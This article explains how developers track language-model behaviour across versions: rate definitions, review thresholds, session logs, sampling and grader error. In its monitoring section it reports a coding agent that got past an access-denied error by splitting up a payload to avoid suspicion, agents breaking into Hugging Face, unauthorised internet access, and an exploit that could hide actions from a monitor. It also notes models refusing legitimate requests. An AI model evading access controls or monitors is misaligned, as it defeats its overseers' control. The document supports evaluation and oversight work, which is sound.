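# Tracking language model behaviour across versions: session logs, trend data and release thresholds

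## What is tracked across versions, and why old scores do not carry over

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The companies that build these models often replace them every few months, and a new model can behave differently from its predecessor as well as being more or less capable. For example, it may refuse more requests or agree more readily with a user who is wrong. Developers and outside auditors track these changes by recording what each model does, counting how often a chosen behaviour appears in the records, and comparing the counts between releases. If the behaviour has worsened by more than a set amount, some also hold the release until people have investigated.

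The unit of the record is the session, one complete interaction with a model from the first input to the last output, including any tool calls (requests the model makes to other software, such as a web search). A version is the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything else that shapes its behaviour in use: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the tools, the sampling settings that govern randomness, and the reasoning setting. Changing the system prompt therefore creates a new version, even if the weights stay the same. A candidate is a version being considered for release.

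A behaviour rate is the share of eligible sessions in which a defined behaviour occurs. A session is eligible only if the behaviour could have occurred in it. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to correct false premises. If a user asks why Australia moved its capital to Sydney, a good answer mentions that the capital is Canberra. Sessions without a false premise are excluded from the count. If 500 of 10,000 logged sessions contain a false premise and the assistant corrects 400 of them, its rate is 80%, rather than the 4% it would be if all sessions were counted.

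A trend series is that rate measured in the same way on successive versions and listed in order. The drop threshold is the size of the fall that triggers a review, or of the rise if the behaviour is unwanted. In the example it is a fall of 5 percentage points from 80%, so a candidate that scores 75% or lower goes to review. A fall of 5% would be only 4 points, which would send a candidate that scores 76% to review too. A release gate is a rule that keeps a candidate from users until a stated condition is met, in this case until the review has taken place. If a developer has a threshold but no gate, the release may go ahead while the review is still under way.

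Some real results resemble the invented series. Arena, a site that compares models, describes Peter Gostev's BullshitBench, a test of 100 nonsensical questions that use genuine technical terms. Three other models judge whether each answer clearly pushes back. OpenAI's models went from 12% clear pushback with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a drop large enough that it would have triggered a review under the 5-point rule.

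A developer can use one log of sessions to notice that a behaviour has changed, to find out why, and to help decide whether to release the candidate. Noticing a change takes only a comparable rate for each version. To find out why it happened, someone has to read the sessions. Perhaps the assistant has stopped correcting people, or perhaps it now puts the correction in a last sentence that the grader (the person, rule or model that scores each session) tends to miss. The release decision needs a rule written before anyone saw the candidate's numbers and a person with the authority to hold the release, and logging supplies neither. These uses are easy to confuse. In the example, the developer must hold a review after a 6-point fall, but the fall does not identify a cause and is not yet a reason to reject the candidate.

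User complaints are a poor way to detect changes in a model, because people's standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Which model people preferred showed no trend in 2024. A 5-point rule applied to the "both are bad" share would have been triggered in about three months, even though the models had not changed.

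### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Public argument about changes between versions grew sharply in July 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. Those versions had dates in their names, but a provider can also change a model without changing its name. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story of the episode.

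The researchers sent both versions the same prompts, with the default system prompt and little randomness. One task asked the model to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. In the current text of the paper, the test set has 1,000 numbers, half prime and half composite. GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, about what random guessing would score, while GPT-3.5's rises from 49.6% to 76.2%.

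The figures that made the news showed a much larger drop, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Fortune (2023) wrongly presented them as the share of attempts on which GPT-4 correctly judged whether a single number, 17077, was prime. The test actually covered 500 different numbers. It also had a worse problem, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that same month in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*: all 500 numbers were prime. A model would therefore score 100% if it labels every number "prime" and zero if it labels every number "composite".

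Narayanan and Kapoor tested the missing composite numbers. They built 500 in the same range, each the product of two primes above 30, so that none could be ruled out as prime by its last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor's interpretation was that all four models were equally bad at the task and only the default guess had changed.

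Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the paper, adding 500 composites drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, noted its publication in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in March 2024. The old and new figures fit together, and the arithmetic is worth doing. In June, GPT-4 recognised 2.4% of the primes, or 12 of 500. A score of 51.1% on the full set means 511 right answers, so it must have got 499 of the 500 composites. In March it got 488 primes, and if that result went into the revision unaltered, 840 right answers overall leave 352 composites, or 70.4%. With *w* as the share of primes in the test set, the accuracy of each version is

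accuracy = *w* × (accuracy on primes) + (1 − *w*) × (accuracy on composites)

and any choice of *w* yields a different story about the same two versions:

| Share of primes in the test set | March GPT-4 | June GPT-4 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 |
| 50% (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| 11% (their share of all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73.4% | 89.1% | +15.7 |
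| 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% | +29.4 |

The two versions would have tied on a test set with about 24% primes. The third row doesn't show that June GPT-4 had become good at arithmetic, since a program that always answers "composite" would also score 89% there. The choice of composites also affects the score. March GPT-4 scored 70.4% on random composites, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and close to zero on the harder ones that Narayanan and Kapoor built.

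The same problem can affect the invented assistant. Suppose it corrects 95% of false premises about geography and 50% of those about medicine. A test set that is two-thirds geography and one-third medicine gives the familiar 80%. If the next set is split evenly between the two, the rate falls to 72.5%, which triggers a review even though nobody has changed the model.

The 2023 finding still reflects a real change in GPT-4's behaviour. Its average reply to the prime question shrank from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June, because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and gave only an answer. That instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March, but made no real difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also found the steps missing. They distinguished capability, meaning what a model can do under some prompt, from behaviour, meaning what it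 does under a particular one, and saw no evidence that capability had declined. A behaviour rate would not settle that question, because it tracks what users get from the prompts they actually write. A product built on the old behaviour can break even when the capability is intact.

The coding task shows more clearly why a change in a rate needs explaining before anyone acts on it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the models 50 easy programming problems and submitted each reply, unedited, to an automatic judge. GPT-4's pass rate dropped from 52% to 10% because the June version had begun to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use to format code, which stopped it from running. With the extra text stripped out, the pass rate rose from 52% to 70%. The 10% figure is the relevant one for a company that feeds replies straight into other software, and the 70% figure for somebody reading code in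 a chat window.

A total score can also hide changes in individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, which the 5-point rule would have allowed, but 12.2% of its answers differed between the two versions. Some of that difference is chance. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that two runs of an unchanged model may not agree. In *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a critic objected that the prime test ran each number only once and suggested twenty runs.

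### Four open model lines, three generations each

Two models over three months are weak evidence for a general rule. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly whether one model's score still holds for the next model of the same name. They took three successive generations from each of four lines of openly downloadable chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) and gave every model the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social bias, ToxiGen covers toxic language, and XSTest covers the refusal of harmless requests. The researchers asked each question in three prompt wordings and averaged the results.

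Four lines, five benchmarks and two steps per line give 40 comparisons between neighbouring generations. The average change, ignoring direction, was 8.00 points. To see how much of that chance might produce, Fan and colleagues simulated scores with each line's accuracy on each benchmark and wording held fixed across generations, so that only sampling noise moved the scores. The average change in the simulation was 2.22 points.

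Of the 40 comparisons, 19 were regressions, or 47.5%. That figure is easy to over-read. If nothing had changed at all, noise would push about half of the comparisons down, so a share near one half is no sign of general decline. What it does undercut is the assumption that a newer model will be at least as good. The scores on TruthfulQA show how little the lines have in common:

| Line | First generation | Second | Third |
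|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 41.8% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% |
| Mistral | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma | 44.8% | 35.2% | 29.7% |

Fan and colleagues report that TruthfulQA accuracy fell by an average of 3.10 points per step. That decline comes entirely from Qwen's last step, a fall of 26.6 points; the other seven steps average a very slight gain. Anyone who had carried Qwen's second-generation score forward would have been wrong by more than half of that score, while a Mistral user could have reused the old score with almost no error.

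If the 5-point rule had applied to every benchmark, it would have triggered reviews in 7 of the 40 comparisons, spread over 5 of the 8 new generations, which is a lot of reviews. This is only a rough guide, because Fan and colleagues decline to set a numeric threshold and their audit has limits.

All twelve models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran in a compressed form with answers capped at 64 tokens, or roughly fifty words, which leaves little room for the one wording that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Four of the five benchmarks are non-standard variants, two of them with labels that the researchers derived by rule, so the scores are not comparable with published ones. The model also changed size in three of the eight steps, although the other five still average 7.68 points. The simulation that produced the 2.22-point figure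 treats results as independent, but every model answered the same questions, so the figure could be too high or too low. Fan and colleagues present the gap as a large descriptive effect, not as a significance test.

For anyone designing a log, the most important limitation is that only totals were kept. Without a record of which questions each model got right, nobody can now check whether a 2-point fall on 200 questions means four correct answers were lost, or forty were lost and thirty-six gained.

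Evidence on larger models is less complete but supports the same conclusion. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested how well three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama releases reproduced relationships in human survey data. The older two got the direction right in 92.9% of cases and the newest in 71.4%, based on only 14 pairs. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 38 models, including leading commercial ones, in short scenes where a user applies pressure, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third gave way 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Here, unlike with Llama, an old score would make newer models look worse than they are. Parikh cautions that release date is correlated with model size and training method, so the trend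 does not show what caused the change.

Some updates change a model's behaviour only slightly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) provides the item-by-item results that Fan and colleagues lacked, for models that judge how well a document answers a search query. It reports substantial churn in all six model families, but from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash the rate of lost items was only 2.3% under one of its two prompts. An old score would have carried over almost unchanged after that update, but the researchers could establish this only by scoring the new version.

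## Decide what to record for each session

A developer who records each session, instead of keeping only totals as Fan and colleagues did, has to choose the fields in advance because most of the information is lost afterwards. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises evaluators to match what they log to the problem they want to diagnose. The version, whether the session was eligible, and the grader's label are enough to notice a drop. Nearly all other fields help find its cause. If the assistant uses tools, an ordinary software log will not be enough. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds the exchanges with the model, the tool use and any messages between agents.

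### One record from the running example

A user asks the assistant why Australia moved its capital to Sydney. The assistant searches the web, writes three paragraphs about Sydney's history, and mentions in the last sentence that the capital is Canberra. The automatic grader misses that sentence and labels the session incorrectly, and a reviewer later corrects the label.

| Field | Value in this session | Later question |
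|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | S-48213 | Which turns and labels belong together? |
| Start time | 12 November 2026, 09:14 UTC | Did the rate move on the day of a release, or before it? |
| Exact weights | Build 7.2, with a hash of the weights file | Did the model itself change? |
| System prompt | Prompt 41, full text on file | Did the instructions change? |
| Tool versions | Web search 3.2 | Did a tool change? |
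| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 800 tokens | Did randomness or the length limit change? |
| Reasoning setting | Low | Did the model have less room to think? |
| Configuration fingerprint | 7c1e…b09 | Which sessions come from the same version? |
| Product surface | Phone app | Is the change confined to one product? |
| Task type | Factual question, geography | Did the mix of questions change? |
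| Chance of selection | 25% | How many sessions does this one stand for? |
| Transcript | Reference to an encrypted file | What did the assistant actually write? |
| Tool calls | One search, five results | Did a search result mislead the assistant? |
| How the session ended | Normally | Did the length limit cut off the answer? |
| Eligible | Yes, false premise present | Does the session count in the denominator? |
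| Grader version | Grader 5 | Did the measure change instead of the model? |
| Label | Not corrected | Does the session count as a success? |
| Reviewer's correction | Corrected, in the last sentence | How often is the grader wrong? |

The transcript is worth keeping along with the label, even though it takes the most storage and carries the most privacy risk, because people often learn what to look for only after the sessions are over. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages in that test had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed that it was a test. Researchers discovered this only later, and could not have done so from pass and fail marks alone.

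Dubois and colleagues also describe searching security-test transcripts for refusals with the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed clear refusals because models phrased them differently, especially from one generation to the next. A developer who had stored only the keyword counts might have mistaken a change in wording for a change in behaviour. Storing the transcripts lets developers write a better grader later and run it on the old sessions too.

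For agents, the transcript should also include the model's written reasoning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that signs of intent often appear there before any action. Long sessions should be kept whole, because some failures appear only in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes failures that pre-release tests had not caught, which the company saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of entire sessions before restoring access.

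Unfinished sessions need a record too. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, which is sensible for their purpose, but developers comparing versions should at least count the runs they remove. If a candidate version hits its length limit more often than the previous one, mostly on hard questions, dropping those sessions raises its measured success rate.

### Why a model name does not identify a version

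OpenAI changed the behaviour of the coding agents its staff use without changing the model. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on a permitted approach. In one attempt, it split up the construction of a payload so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI concluded that the wording of the developer prompt (much like a system prompt) had encouraged this. Rewriting the prompt made such incidents rarer but did not end them. A log that recorded only the model's name would have shown the rate falling without showing why.

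A fingerprint of the whole configuration solves most of this. The developer writes the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the tool definitions and all the settings into one file, always in the same order, and runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256. The fingerprint is the resulting 64-character string, which stays the same unless the file changes, even by a comma. Sessions with the same fingerprint can be counted together, and an unfamiliar fingerprint is a sign that somebody has changed the configuration without announcing it.

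The fingerprint shows that two configurations differ but not where, so the log needs the separate fields too. Many system prompts contain today's date, so each day would appear to be a new version unless the developer hashes the template with the date left blank. The web pages behind a search tool can also change while its version number stays the same, so the assistant's answers may change without a change in the fingerprint.

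A company that rents a model from a provider never sees the weights, so it can't verify which version ran, even when the provider reports a dated name. It can still record what the provider reports. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard fields from an open-source project for monitoring software, has one field for the model that the application requested and another for the model that responded. The example values are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613", and only the second would have distinguished the March and June versions of 2023. OpenTelemetry also warns that the provider's name in the record may be wrong, since many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and may pass them to models from other companies.

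The OpenTelemetry list covers much of the record above: a conversation identifier, the sampling settings, the system instructions, tool definitions, tool calls and their results, the reason a reply ended, and a grader's label with its explanation. It has a field for the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning, but none for the reasoning setting, the exact weights, the grader's version or a reviewer's correction, so a developer has to add those. The fingerprint could go in the existing field for the agent's version.

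Default settings can also leave out data that a team needs. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, notes that OpenTelemetry's tool for recording calls to OpenAI models omits the text of prompts and replies by default, so a team could log for months without recording any text to grade. Tool definitions can be long, and OpenTelemetry's standard recommends omitting their optional parts by default, but a reworded tool description can change how a model behaves. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development" in April 2026, so field names may change in the middle of a trend series.

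### Which sessions to keep

The simplest choice is to store every session, even if the developer grades only some. If that is too expensive, the developer can keep a uniform sample, in which every session has the same chance of selection. Rates calculated from the sample need no correction, but it will contain few rare cases. In the running example, a 10% sample of the 10,000 sessions would include about 50 with a false premise, so each would change the rate for that group by 2 percentage points.

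A stratified sample divides the sessions into groups and takes a larger share from the groups that matter most. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for choosing transcripts to read: if mental health crises make up 5% of conversations but are critical to the assessment, the analyst should sample them at a higher rate. However, the raw rate in the sample then no longer matches the true rate. Suppose that in one month 400 eligible sessions concern geography, where the assistant corrects 95%, and 200 concern medicine, where it corrects 50%. The true rate is 480 out of 600, or 80%. The developer keeps a quarter of the geography sessions and all of the medical ones, which gives 95 corrections in 100 sessions and 100 in 200. Pooling them gives 195 out of 300, or 65%, so the developer reviews a version that has nothing wrong with it.

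The repair is to count each session as many times as the number of sessions it stands for. If *p* is a session's chance of selection, its weight is 1/*p*, and

rate = (sum of the weights of corrected sessions) / (sum of the weights of all eligible sessions)

Each geography session has a weight of 4 and each medical session a weight of 1. The estimate is (4 × 95 + 100) / (4 × 100 + 200) = 480/600, which is 80% again. This works only if the log records each session's chance of selection, so the record above has a field for it.

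Many teams keep only the flagged sessions, those that a user complained about or an automatic monitor picked out. These are the best sessions to read when looking for failures, but they cannot give a rate. Take the 500 eligible sessions again, and a monitor that flags 60 of the 100 failures and, by mistake, 20 of the 400 successes:

| Sessions | Corrected | Not corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
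| All eligible | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Flagged | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 380 | 40 | 90.5% |
| Random 5% of those not flagged | 19 | 2 | 90.5% |

The 25% depends on the monitor at least as much as on the assistant. If an updated monitor caught only 30 of the 100 failures, the flagged set would contain 20 corrected sessions and 30 uncorrected ones. The share corrected would rise from 25% to 40% even though the assistant had not changed.

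A small random sample of the unflagged sessions corrects the bias. Each of the 21 sessions in the last row represents 20, so the estimate is (20 + 20 × 19) / (80 + 20 × 21) = 400/500, or 80%. This estimate is imprecise. If the sample had happened to include three uncorrected sessions instead of two, the estimate would be 76%, and with four it would be 72%, which triggers a review. Estimating a rate with this design takes a much larger random sample than checking whether the monitor misses anything.

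### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which it described in March 2026, is one of the largest session-logging efforts any developer has publicly outlined. According to Tarre, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking had by then reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. The monitor receives the full conversation, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their outputs. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups.

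The monitor gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level. The highest level is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims of its own, and no real session had reached it. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the agents as a test. The monitor finished its review within 30 minutes of the end of a session and then alerted people. The 30 minutes does not include any human review that follows.

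A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, but the rate of misbehaviour could be higher. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees reported separately, but this is only partly reassuring, because employees report what they happen to notice.

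OpenAI expanded the system after July 2026, when agents in one of its security tests broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company admitted the incident began in internal evaluations where no such monitor was running. The March coverage figure was for internal coding use and did not include those tests. In the system OpenAI described on 29 October, classifiers that use little compute screen most activity by reading patterns inside the model. A random 5% of what they pass also goes to the next layer, because OpenAI says it is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. All internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skips this screen and goes straight to a model that reviews the session.

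High-priority alerts now typically reach staff within 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. During a training run in September, the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

A monitor can cover most sessions and still miss some of the actions in them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the exploit.

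### Privacy and the users who are missing

Staff using company tools are comparatively easy to log. OpenAI is more restrained with the public. NDTV Profit reports that the company does not routinely pass flagged sessions from outside customers to its human reviewers. This protects customers, but it leaves the field for the reviewer's correction mostly empty, and those corrections are the best evidence of how often the grader errs on real traffic.

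OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, and Dubois and colleagues advise filtering it out while preparing the log. But filtering can hide the behaviour under study. Removing all place names would turn the example question into "Why did [place] move its capital to [place]?", and a grader could not tell that the premise is false. The safer order is to grade first, inside a restricted system, and then remove names and contact details before anyone else gets access. Anyone who grades the sessions later will have only the filtered text, so the developer should check on a few sessions that filtering does not change the labels.

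Dubois and colleagues also say that an analyst reading a chatbot log should know whether users were aware of being recorded. Users who know they are being recorded may ask different things, so even rewording the notice can change the mix of sessions.

Some users refuse to be recorded, and some business contracts forbid it. Weighting the logged sessions cannot correct for this, because the excluded sessions had no chance of selection. If excluded users account for 20% of eligible sessions, and the assistant corrects 60% of their false premises against 85% for everyone else, the true rate is 80% but the logged rate is 85%. A constant gap does limited harm to a trend series, but a change in who is excluded can distort it much more. In this example, if the developer introduces the opt-out together with a candidate that is 5 points worse for every user, the logged rate stays at 80% while the true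 rate falls from 80% to 75%.

The developer can at least count the excluded sessions without reading them and publish their share next to the success rate. If a fifth of eligible sessions are excluded and the assistant succeeded in 85% of the rest, the overall success rate must lie between 68% (if it failed in all the excluded sessions) and 88% (if it succeeded in all of them). To calculate this range, the developer has to guess how many of the excluded sessions were eligible.

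Deciding how long to keep transcripts involves a similar trade-off. Once the developer deletes an old version's transcripts, it can't score them with a new grader. Transcripts of tests that use the developer's own prompts contain no user data, so the developer can keep them for as long as the series runs and delete real conversations sooner.

### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that sort job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products, but an ordinary question-answering assistant would not usually be included. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and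 end of each use and the people who verified a match. For everything else, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to aai-institute. A configuration fingerprint would help to show when a system changed, but Article 12 does not require one.

The current text of the AI Act requires both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation using it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows this text with the changes marked. Authorities can demand access to the provider's logs with a reasoned request. The Act's ten-year retention period applies to technical documentation, not to logs. Six months may cover only one or two versions of a model that the developer replaces every few months,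 so a developer who deletes logs after six months will soon have no older sessions to regrade.

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left these logging articles unchanged but delayed when they start to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The law also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order a company to retain data if that company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. A developer that wants to search its logs for bias may process sensitive data such as health or ethnicity only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must delete that data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

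The Act does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A developer that runs a candidate version on its own test prompts therefore has no duty under the Act to log those sessions, even though the release decision may depend on them.

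## Define each behaviour and score it

The eligibility and label fields in the session record depend on a written definition of the behaviour. A definition such as "corrects false premises" is too vague. It doesn't specify what counts as an opportunity or a correction, how to label a hedge, or whether to count turns, sessions or users, so two careful people could report very different rates from the same log.

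### Nine definitions applied to ten sessions

Take ten invented sessions from five users:

| Session | User | What the user wrote | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A | One question per session, each with a false premise | Clearly corrected all four |
| 5 | B | A question with a false premise, then a second that repeats it | Accepted the premise, then clearly corrected it |
| 6 | C | A question with a false premise | Replied that the claim "may not be entirely accurate" |
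| 7 | D | A request for a speech about Australia moving its capital to Sydney | Wrote the speech without comment |
| 8 | D | Three questions, each with a different false premise | Clearly corrected the first and accepted the other two |
| 9 | E | A question with a true premise | Answered it |
| 10 | E | A question with a true premise | Wrongly told the user that the premise was false |

| What the developer counts | Count | Rate |
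|---|---|---|
| Eligible sessions with at least one clear correction | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| The same, with all ten sessions in the denominator | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| The same, without the writing task (session 7) | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| The same, with the hedge counted as a correction | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| The same, with the hedged session left out | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Eligible sessions with every false premise corrected | 4 of 8 | 50% |
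| Turns with a false premise that the assistant corrected | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Average of each user's own session rate | 4 users | 63% |
| Users with every false premise corrected | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The same replies produce rates from 25% to 88%, depending on the scoring rule. A larger log would not make the rates agree, because they measure different things. Counting turns gives long sessions more weight, while averaging over users stops user A, who accounts for half of the eligible sessions, from dominating the result. The stricter session rule suits topics where a single uncorrected error can do harm. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, applies a similar rule to conversations in which a simulated user seeks help with election abuses. It reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout in 98% or 99% of these conversations, depending on the product.

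Session 7 is easy to overlook because the user didn't ask a question. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested 300 false premises, such as a request to analyse why Bitcoin passed $200,000 in 2024, and found that models are less likely to correct a false premise in a routine task request, even when they know the fact. A developer should therefore report tasks and questions separately, so that a change in the proportion of each doesn't look like a change in the assistant.

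The grader that decides eligibility should see only the user's message. A grader that also sees the reply may notice a false premise mainly when the assistant points it out, so the assistant's failures are left out of the denominator. If the grader recognises all 400 of the corrected premises in the running example but only half of the 100 uncorrected ones, the rate becomes 400 out of 450, or 89%, instead of 80%. Some developers skip the eligibility step. Anthropic scores eight kinds of misleading behaviour even in sessions where they are unlikely to come up, and says the scores are therefore most useful for comparing models with each other. The comparison works as long as every model gets the same mix of sessions.

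The scoring rules should specify how to count hedged answers. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses a five-point scale. An answer that may recognise the false claim but never clearly calls it false gets a 2, one that refuses or says the claim needs checking gets a 3, and clear corrections get a 4 or 5. Kaplan, who measured whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow topic) made two small models less safe, counted every hedge as a failure. Either rule can work if the developer chooses it in advance and stores the more detailed label. For example, if the previous version clearly corrected 80% of false claims and the candidate hedges on a tenth of those, the pass rate falls to 72% if hedges count as failures but does not change if they count as passes.

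Some replies fit no category, for instance because the model misunderstood the question. Kaplan's grader had to assign these a label anyway. Excluding these replies did not change the main findings, but three marginal ones disappeared, including a 6-point effect that would have triggered a review under the 5-point rule.

The definition should also state whether a higher score is better. The LessWrong post *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card* describes an Anthropic chart captioned "Dishonesty rate", on which Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 80.0%, although the context suggested that the chart showed honesty. The figure matches one in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, which reports that Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of false premises and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 76.0%. Anyone who trusted the caption would have read a 4-point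 improvement as a decline.

### Pair each behaviour with its excess

A properly calculated correction rate counts only sessions with a false premise, so it excludes session 10, where the assistant contradicted a user who was right. Suppose a candidate version challenges users more readily. Its correction rate rises from 80% to 90%, but needless contradictions rise from 1% to 5% of the sessions without a false premise. Across the 500 logged sessions with a false premise and the 9,500 without, the candidate makes 50 more corrections and 380 more needless contradictions. A developer who tracked only the correction rate would conclude that the candidate had improved.

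Matched prompts make it easy to measure how often a model objects to sound requests. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models 400 requests for recommendations in two versions, identical except that one contained a faulty premise. The models detected 49.45% of the faulty premises and wrongly criticised only 0.55% of the sound requests. They objected to the faulty version and accepted the sound one in 49.05% of the pairs. With so few wrong objections, these models could object more often. However, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me* finds that weak premise-checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse. Its second scale covers sound questions and gives the lowest score to an answer that alleges a false premise.

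Refusal needs the same treatment. Anthropic gave its models 61 prohibited coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, ten times each. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%. Since both figures rose, a general increase in caution can't explain the improvement. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It flattered users less, but "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or moralising, became slightly more common.

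### Why one overall score can stay still

Combining these measures into one score discards the information that the pairs provide. If a developer averages seven behaviour rates and one falls by 14 points while the others stay the same, the average falls by only 2. Under a rule that triggers a review when the average falls by 5 points, that one rate would have to fall by 35, and gains in other behaviours could cancel even a loss that large.

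In Kaplan's preliminary run, which covered seven dimensions of behaviour, the overall score did not change after training on harmful advice, although the scores for seeking resources beyond the task and accepting human oversight shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two dimensions, because dimensions chosen for their large effects tend to show smaller ones when measured again. With the new questions, the drop in the score for seeking resources shrank from about 18 points to 12.

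Results for a single behaviour can also vary by type of error. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images over repeated turns with false premises. The models most often corrected mistakes about an object's identity, doing so in about 56% of such turns on average. When the mistake was about the object's location, they more often answered the main question without correcting the error. The wording of the particular errors may explain some of the difference. Even so, the log should record the type of error, because a fall in one type might not show in the total.

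### What grader error does to a rate

People can't read every session, so a language model usually does most of the grading. Its sensitivity is the share of truly corrected sessions that it labels "corrected". Its specificity is the share of truly uncorrected sessions that it labels "not corrected". Suppose both are 90%, and the assistant truly corrected 800 of 1,000 eligible sessions. The grader recognises 720 of the 800 and wrongly adds 20 of the other 200, so it reports 740, or 74%. In general,

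observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the true rate falls to 70%, the grader reports 63% + 3% = 66%. The 10-point fall now looks like 8 points. Subtracting the equation for one version from the equation for the next shows why:

observed change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call the term in brackets Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.8 here. A true fall of 5 points would appear as 4 and escape the 5-point rule, which would trigger a review only after a true fall of 6.25 points. Rearranging the first equation recovers the true rate:

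true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two versions this gives (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 80% and (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 70%.

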